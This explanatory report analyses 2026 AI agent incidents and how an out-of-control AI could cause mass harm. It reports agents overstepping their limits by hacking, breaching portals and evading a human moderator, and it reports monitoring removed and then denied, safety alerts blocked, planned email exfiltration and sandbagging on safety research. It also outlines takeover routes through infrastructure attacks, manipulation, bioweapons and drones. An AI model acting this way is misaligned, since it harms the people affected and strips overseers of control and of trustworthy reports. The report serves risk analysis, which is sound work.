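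The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American reports that Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple, and that AISI saw signs of a new and possibly deceptive kind of behaviour, whose severity it had not anticipated. AISI is a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models, so the incident is a reason to doubt that a state would contain such agents better than a company, though one incident can't settle that.

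AISI has since tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on software suppliers that nobody had asked it to target, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had looked much better behaved than Sol on OpenAI's own tests. Both results can be true, because the rates depend heavily on the situation and the instructions, and a more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts. A model can therefore do better on its developer's tests and still become more dangerous in a situation those tests don't cover.

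### Agents that nobody asked to hack

Some OpenAI agents also overstepped their limits while looking up information, a more ordinary task than a hacking test. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave agents timed web-research tasks and meant them to read the internet but not write to it. In May the agents found that they could edit DSEWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, and turned it into another message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, and Fortune (2026) reports that they exchanged tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

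According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator first cleaned up the pages on 2 June. On 19 June, after activity had surged, the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". They were working around a person who was trying to stop them, in a task that had nothing to do with hacking. This wasn't resistance to shutdown, because the moderator wasn't their operator and had no authority over them.

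The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Common Dreams reports that the researchers who uncovered the episode think OpenAI knew about it by 21 June. It also cites a Reuters report that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at such behaviour, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its agents engaged in hacking, and it publicly confirmed the episode only in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that neither category clearly covers agents posting on a wiki.

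The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that another agent bypassed the controls of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read files that weren't public, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. This happened in June, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

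The incidents closest to the question of whether a country's own AI could harm it involved an American company's agents on US government websites. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal sites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives two examples. Agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Agents also found developer keys for government data and used them to collect information that was already public. The Associated Press places the second case at the Department of Education, while a Bulgarian report, *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*,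 places it at the Census Bureau.

The evaluation group Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider reports that Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on websites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI.

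The confirmed US cases caused almost no harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. These cases show that a developer's agents can act on the developer's own government without anyone intending it. The systems they reached held little worth protecting, so the cases don't show that the agents could have done serious damage.

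### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

By December 2026, the most relevant new cases came from routine work inside OpenAI. They are known because OpenAI has been publishing them since September under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it released with six initial reports. This openness may partly explain OpenAI's large share of the known incidents, and a company that has published no reports has not necessarily had fewer incidents.

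In one case, GPT-6 Astra was adapting a user's code to match a reference version that had no monitoring. It removed the monitoring from the user's code, then denied doing so when the user asked. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol blocked automatic alerts to OpenAI's safety team because it had an old instruction not to send messages on Slack, the service that carried the alerts. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* reports that OpenAI is designing new tests of whether its models deliberately evade monitoring. Sol seems to have applied an instruction too literally. The same mistake could explain Astra's deletion, but not its false answer afterwards.

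On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative guess that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

OpenAI staff also noticed that Astra did worse on work that was supposed to make AI safer. It added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of a test in which OpenAI described matching coding tasks either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities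 work. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to hold back. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, suggests that Astra may find these tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly, though he has no evidence of a strategy. AISI's earlier tests had found no sabotage of safety research by Astra. The new result is troubling even if Williams is right, because developers increasingly use AI to help make AI safe and would have trouble noticing that the help was worse than it could be.

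Models have also done harm through faults in ordinary use, with no sign of resistance. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and entire working databases without their consent.

IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* describes a November breach of an unclassified system that the CIA used. Reports have linked the breach to an AI hacking tool that the FBI had warned people were using for attacks. The attackers' identity remains unclear. This case belongs in neither group. If the link is right, it was misuse, since the AI did what its users wanted.

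### The pauses in training

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks that summer. In September it paused training of its latest models again, hours after it disclosed the incidents on US government sites. OpenAI attributed this second pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

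On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI did release the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi reviews its safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it shows more awareness of being tested, is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, and is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI was willing to delay a product because of these problems, but it didn't wait until it had solved them.

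### How close was this to a takeover attempt?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the Hugging Face incident included most of the steps of a takeover attempt. Agents that should have been isolated found each other, organised themselves, gained administrator rights in their developer's systems, experimented with falsifying their records and used stolen credentials to get into another company's servers. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure, and that the same could easily happen in financial markets.

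Others think the agent went too far in trying to pass a test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective much further than its developers intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI stresses the unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the instructions and software that surround the models in its public products reduced their tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

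The milder reading is right about the motive. The agents' goal was to pass an exercise, whereas a takeover requires a goal that makes lasting power worth having. The attack also faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended and the break-in had produced little to help them fool the scorer. Tests may also exaggerate how badly models behave. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports an OpenAI finding that the models that think most about how they are being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

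But the case for alarm doesn't depend on the agents' motive. They acquired most of what a takeover attempt would need without wanting power for its own sake, and another group with a longer-lasting goal could presumably have used the same methods. Misconfigured tests and disabled filters also can't explain the wiki or the missing monitoring, since neither involved an assigned hacking task. And the conditions that made the July test unusual would be normal in a military hacking unit, so the agents' good behavior in a consumer product would do little to reassure a state that used them for espionage.

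No published account of these incidents reports a physical injury. AISI was the only government body running any of the agents, and it did so in a test that used private companies' models. No known case involves a system run by a military or intelligence agency, but these agencies would have strong reasons to keep such a case secret.

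## How could an AI out of control kill people on a large scale, and how likely is it?

To kill people on a large scale, an AI would need machines it can operate over a network or people who will act for it. Writers who worry about this mostly describe five routes: attacking infrastructure, recruiting or manipulating people, making biological weapons, seizing drones and robots, and drawing countries into war. Several of these are among the scenarios whose harm Stix and colleagues estimated, though they deliberately didn't estimate how likely each one is. Researchers have tested AI's hacking and persuasion quite directly, but they know much less about whether an AI could use those skills to kill people.

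### Attacks on infrastructure

An AI agent trying to black out a city would have to break into a utility's network, reach the computers that run its physical equipment, and cause a failure that engineers couldn't quickly fix. Most deaths would come later, as hospital generators ran out of fuel, water pumps stopped and homes went unheated, so the toll would depend heavily on how long the outage lasted.

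The UK's AISI tests AI models on the first part of this chain, using a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the entire attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is only weak evidence that it could take over a well-defended network. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of this, because it succeeded against a real company.

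Neither case involved industrial equipment. Utilities often keep the computers that run pumps and turbines separate from their office networks, and crews can usually restart a grid that an attacker has only switched off. An outage of several months would probably require physical damage to parts that are slow to replace. An AI would also have a reason not to attack the grid, since the data centres it runs in need electricity. It might gain more by threatening a blackout, or by causing a local one that kept engineers away from its servers.

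Cyberattacks might matter most as a first step towards the other routes, as Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, argued in an older interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By the time an AI is piloting robots that shoot people, he said, it has already done many other things it wasn't supposed to do. Its operators could in principle notice these earlier actions, but they may not do so in time. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

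### Recruiting and manipulating people

An AI without a body could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving, threatening or persuading them. It might ask a courier to move a package, a technician to plug in a device, or an official to delay an investigation. It could also persuade its own supervisors that a worrying result was harmless.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI, and some to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved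 opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, while the AI moved it by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster, than the debaters. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It may therefore lose much of its advantage in a phone call or a short text exchange, though it could still hold thousands of such conversations at once.

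Getting someone to commit a crime is much harder than changing their view of a policy. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The new experiments don't test that prediction, since people give up nothing by supporting a policy and many are glad to give to charity.

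An AI might not need to be unusually persuasive to recruit helpers. If it approached a million people and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have ten. Criminals and intelligence services already recruit people by offering money. But mass recruitment is hard to keep secret, because some of the 999,990 people who didn't agree would call the police. An AI that needed secrecy would do better to mislead a few people who already had useful access and hide who they were working for.

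### Biological weapons

Many accounts of AI catastrophe include a pathogen because it is the only one of these weapons that multiplies by itself after release. Somebody would have to choose or design the pathogen, obtain the materials, produce it in a laboratory and spread it. AI already helps with the knowledge these steps require, but people still have to do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared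 with 5 of the 76 without it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

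The models in this trial date from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 is more worrying. Anthropic found that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and few outsiders could test the model.

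The trial measured what novices can do with a helpful assistant, and the system card is about people who want a weapon and have an AI to advise them, so neither finding quite fits an AI that has escaped. An escaped AI would already have the knowledge but would need people to do the work. It could try to hire trained biologists, who would avoid the clumsiness that held the novices back, and hide the purpose of the work from them. The least tested part of this route is whether the AI could get a dangerous project past suppliers, colleagues and safety officers. It would also need a reason to kill people whose work kept its hardware running, unless it had already found a substitute for them.

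### Drones and robots

Armed machines would let an AI use force without human helpers. It could hack them, but it might not have to. If a military already lets an AI agent direct its drones, the agent would only need to stop following orders.

There is little direct evidence about this route. None of the published incidents involved an armed machine, and no known test measures whether an agent could take over a fleet of drones and keep control of it. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who compared the Hugging Face attack to a takeover attempt, says a more powerful AI could commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure, according to BetaKit (2026). He expects AI that powerful in the coming years.

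An AI that seized a fleet of drones would be limited by supply, because drones need charging or fuel, spare parts and ammunition, all of which people provide. It could perhaps kill thousands of people in a crowded city before its stocks ran out. To keep fighting an army for months, it would need factories that it controlled or workers who obeyed it. This limit will weaken as robots take over more of the manufacturing and maintenance, but nobody has yet shown that robots can run such a supply chain alone.

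### Drawing the country into war

An AI might start a war by attacking a rival's networks in its own country's name, feeding leaders false intelligence, or giving bad advice in a crisis. States would then do the killing with weapons they already have, so the AI would need less physical capability for this route than for any other.

The most detailed evidence on AI advice comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation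 occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats in these games. The table gives the percentage of those 14 seats in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
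| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column happened because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

Eight of the options were concessions, but no model ever chose one. Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. A government that had tested the model only in crises without a deadline would have dangerously underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons.

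Earlier studies had similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a version of GPT-4 without safety training launched a full nuclear attack and gave world peace as its reason. Payne also cites a study of a simulated US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

His own study had no human players, so it can't show whether real leaders would have done better in the same game. The briefings described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which may have encouraged the models to act that way. Every game ended with a winner, so the models had little reason to concede. A model that recommends a nuclear strike when its operators have asked it to play a ruthless leader hasn't escaped their control, and a real president could ignore its advice. The study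 is better evidence against relying on AI advisers in a crisis than for the idea that an AI would start a war on its own initiative.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia took no part in either statement, neither is a treaty, and neither provides a way to check compliance. The Western pledge also covers actions critical to informing the decision, while the US–Chinese one mentions only the decision itself. A leader could therefore launch missiles in response to an attack fabricated by an AI without breaking the US–Chinese agreement.

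### Christiano's scenario

Christiano's account of an AI takeover combines most of these routes. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than humans decide what happens, and humans cannot reverse it. He set out this account in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public lecture series in Toronto, and in an interview with Patel. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he adds that the takeover would be so complete that anyone who tried to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

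Christiano asks what would happen if much more capable agents failed the way OpenAI's did in July. His scenario begins with ordinary training, which he thinks produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on the first lecture, gives the steps. The AI first takes control of one company, then spreads to the internet, takes over other organisations and wins people to its side. Each gain makes the next one easier. By then it sees people as obstacles, so it would prefer them to be distracted and the systems they rely on to be hacked.

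According to the introduction to the lectures, two of the escalations in this scenario were absent in July. The agents didn't treat humans as obstacles, and they didn't aim to take over completely. Christiano thinks that both could follow from the same pursuit of a high score. An agent that has seized its own scoring system could lose its high score if people find out, and the surest way to keep the score is to prevent anyone from taking it back.

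Christiano expects this soon because companies are automating AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. He estimates that fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). When this would start is far less clear. He writes that full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

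Recent evidence has made him more worried. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he pointed to a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier. He also cited the surge of mathematical results from AI in October, and data from Anthropic suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with the private data and came to a similar conclusion, but they couldn't publish the results, so outsiders can't check one of the main reasons for his alarm.

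The step from a single company to the rest of the world most needs defending. Zvi (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, largely agrees with Christiano but identifies this step as the one many people won't believe. He lists several ways the AI might not get that far. It might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, it might decide that the risks are too great, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to fix. The July attack faded in roughly this way.

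That ending doesn't rule out the scenario, because the agents had no way to keep themselves running and may not have had that goal. But it means the 2026 incidents are much better evidence for the early steps than for the later ones. No agent is known to have recruited people for a campaign against their own government, survived a determined effort to remove it, or used one captured organisation to capture many more.

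Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, if nobody could keep the environment habitable, but he doesn't claim that everyone would die. In his September statement he went further and wrote that permanently losing control of a superintelligence could result in "most people" dying.

### Would the physical world slow it down?

Many critics accept that AI will become very capable at working with information but doubt that this is enough to kill people on a large scale. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or deliberate damage to the climate.

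The researchers concluded that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A pathogen might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to find and kill people in isolated communities. An AI might be able to heat the planet beyond what humans could survive, but this would take an industry producing huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. In each case the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep itself running without human maintenance, and enough skill at persuasion or deception to get human help and avoid detection. The researchers couldn't show that AI was definitely an extinction threat in any of the three cases, but they couldn't rule it out either.

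This is reassuring about extinction but much less so about mass death. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors would not meet RAND's test for extinction, but it would still be the worst disaster in history. An AI could kill a large part of a country's population without the final steps that make extinction so difficult, such as hunting down remote survivors. An AI that only wanted to remove opposition could also stop long before those steps.

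In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how fast people put it to use. Hospitals, banks, armies and power companies adopt new technology slowly because mistakes can do serious damage and because regulations and habits take years to change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to find and fix problems. They also question the assumption, common in takeover stories, that people would give an AI great power before it had proved reliable when less was at stake.

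The argument works well for harm that depends on consent, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid that a utility has let it run. It works less well for break-ins, which don't need consent. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to let OpenAI's agents onto its servers. Slow adoption may also leave a hospital or utility with older software that is easier to attack. Governments that feared a rival was ahead might skip the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

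Physical bottlenecks are harder to get around. An AI can copy software in seconds, but it can't speed up the growth of cells in a laboratory or the delivery of a transformer. Christiano answers that AI could get people to do this work and that it may soon have large numbers of robots. BetaKit reports his wider forecast that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. If he is right, the bottlenecks may only postpone the danger, but if AI improves more slowly, they could give governments years to respond to visible failures. The two sides therefore disagree more about how capable AI will be when it runs into these limits than about how the physical world works.

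### How likely is it?

Christiano's figures have received the most attention, partly because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reduced this to a single number, but Christiano's wording allows a wider range. If closeness is measured by ratio, any risk above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

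In September he had given a lower estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, which relied on a report by Gizmodo. His estimate may have more than doubled in two months, or he may have described a similar belief less precisely. In the interview he also said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

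The much higher figure of about 50% comes from the lectures, where Christiano said that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He gave no date for this and hoped that the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to take the fastest path. He also said that any number was a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to work from.

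Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of takeover in the coming year depends heavily on how soon superintelligence arrives. In the interview, he gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow down. If all of the coming year's risk comes from superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Someone who accepted that 30% but thought superintelligence had only a 3% chance of arriving within the year would put the risk of takeover that year at about 1%. Christiano didn't do this calculation, and his two figures come with slightly different conditions, but it shows that two people can agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be and still differ tenfold on the risk for the coming year.

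Other researchers have given figures for the narrower outcome of extinction. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% over that period was not an unreasonable estimate. The same report quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks AI could worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears.

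In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from a human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, which suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022.

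In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paired specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and had them debate each other's forecasts for months. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the superforecasters gave about 2%.

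| Source | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | None reported | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Current course | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | No date | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone dies | 10 years | None reported | Over 10% |
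| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | No date | None | 5% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | None | 12% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | None | About 2% (median) |

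Both sets of group forecasts predate the incidents of 2026 and most of the recent progress in AI, so the same people might now give higher numbers. The newer individual estimates may be unrepresentative, because journalists seek out researchers with striking views, and people who choose to work on AI risk were probably more worried about it to begin with. Infobae also reports Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone.

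These figures don't measure the probability that a country's own AI will kill large numbers of its people. A takeover could leave most people alive, and Christiano would still count it as a disaster because humans would no longer govern themselves. A loss of control that killed 50,000 people before engineers regained control would be a national catastrophe, but it wouldn't count as a takeover, as extinction or as the death of a tenth of humanity. The published estimates therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk to a single population. Estimating that risk would also require some idea of where the damage would fall.

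## Would the country that built the AI be hit first?

The controlling country is the most likely first victim of an escaped AI, because that is where the AI is most likely to have access to important systems and to face people trying to stop it. But software spreads easily, and other countries may be less able to defend themselves, so most of the victims could still be foreign.

### Access, and the people who could switch it off

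Researchers can't yet reliably measure what an AI can do or is inclined to do. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that governments look at things operators can see and change: where they deploy the AI, its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world) and its permissions (what they authorise it to do with those affordances). An agent at an electricity company might have a network connection to the substations but permission only to read their data. An agent that ignores its instructions can exceed that permission and do anything the connection allows.

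Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among the high-stakes settings for AI. Governments would rather not give a rival country's system access to any of these. A Chinese ministry is unlikely to let an American model run its air defences, and the Pentagon would be just as wary of a Chinese one. A country's most capable AI will therefore tend to have more access to such systems at home than abroad.

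That access can become dangerous long before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to give AI more access, and that solving alignment wouldn't end the danger, because malfunctions would still occur. The country that builds the best systems may reach it first, because it has used them for longer and in more places. It would also have the most to lose from switching them off. A country that adopted the same technology ten years later might still employ people who could do the work without AI.

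The controlling country's engineers and officials are also best placed to stop the system. A foreign government could attack the data centre or ask for a shutdown, but it couldn't order one. Rendall and colleagues describe how the ability to shut down an AI could lead to conflict. If people fear that the AI will gain power over them, and the AI expects them to shut it down, each side has a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

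This explains why an AI might act against its operators better than it explains why ordinary residents would die. An AI could disable a monitoring tool or lock a dozen engineers out of a server without hurting anyone, while attacking a city would alert the whole government. The population is in most danger if the AI can't protect itself without damaging something people depend on, or if the government's attempts to stop it cause such damage.

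People who want their country to win a race to superintelligence often assume that a superintelligence could overpower a rival superpower's armed forces. If so, it could presumably also overpower those of the country that built it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his student Devanshu Singh treat superintelligence as a matter of public safety in their essay "Bounding Superpowers" (2024). They write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, which introduces the journal that published the essay, Christensen (2024) describes the essay's subject as how constitutional republicanism can help with the problem of superintelligence. Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007) set out this republican tradition, which holds that people need protection from their own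 state as well as from foreign attack, and that they get it by dividing power so that nobody can dominate.

From the standpoint of republican political theory, a superintelligence threatens the public at home whether or not it obeys, because either whoever commands it or the system itself would have power that no court or legislature can check. This gives citizens good reason to fear their own country's superintelligence, but it doesn't show that foreigners would be safer, since power that no domestic institution could limit would probably extend abroad too.

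### Why the damage might land abroad

An AI trying to escape its domestic operators could also leave the country. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself over the internet. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests it could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. But large models need specialised computers, so an AI couldn't run on just any machine. The most exposed foreign countries would be those with large data centres, or with governments willing to provide them.

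Commercial sales can have a similar effect even if the AI never escapes. If a developer sells one model in 100 countries, any fault in the model is present in each country from the day customers there install it. Foreign customers may know less about the fault than the developer's own government does, and they have no authority over the developer. The incidents of 2026 showed no clear bias toward the home country. OpenAI agents probed US government sites, but similar agents turned up on an Australian government portal and a German wiki.

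An AI usually has the deepest access to systems in its own country, but military AI may be an exception. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. To prepare such an attack, an agent would need to map the rival's networks and gain access to them. If it then stopped obeying orders, it might be able to black out the rival's cities immediately but have almost no information about the grid at home. The controlling country would still be in danger, because the rival would probably take the blackout for a deliberate attack.

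Weak states could suffer more even if they had no part in building the AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't between great powers. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A losing army has reason to deploy an AI before testing it properly. In a long war, a government that has lost many of its officials may let AI take over intelligence, coordination and decisions. Fighting also makes it harder to notice that a system is misbehaving, work out which system is responsible and intervene.

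Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. They don't estimate its probability, because any figure would seem more precise than the evidence allows. The argument depends on weaker states or armed groups getting highly capable AI, perhaps because a developer publishes a model for anyone to run. The effect could even reverse if AI supported human officials instead of replacing them, or if AI monitoring made trouble easier to spot. They also compare kinds of conflict, not the country that built the AI with other countries. Their comparison supports the narrower point that a country can be badly exposed to an AI it neither built nor controls.

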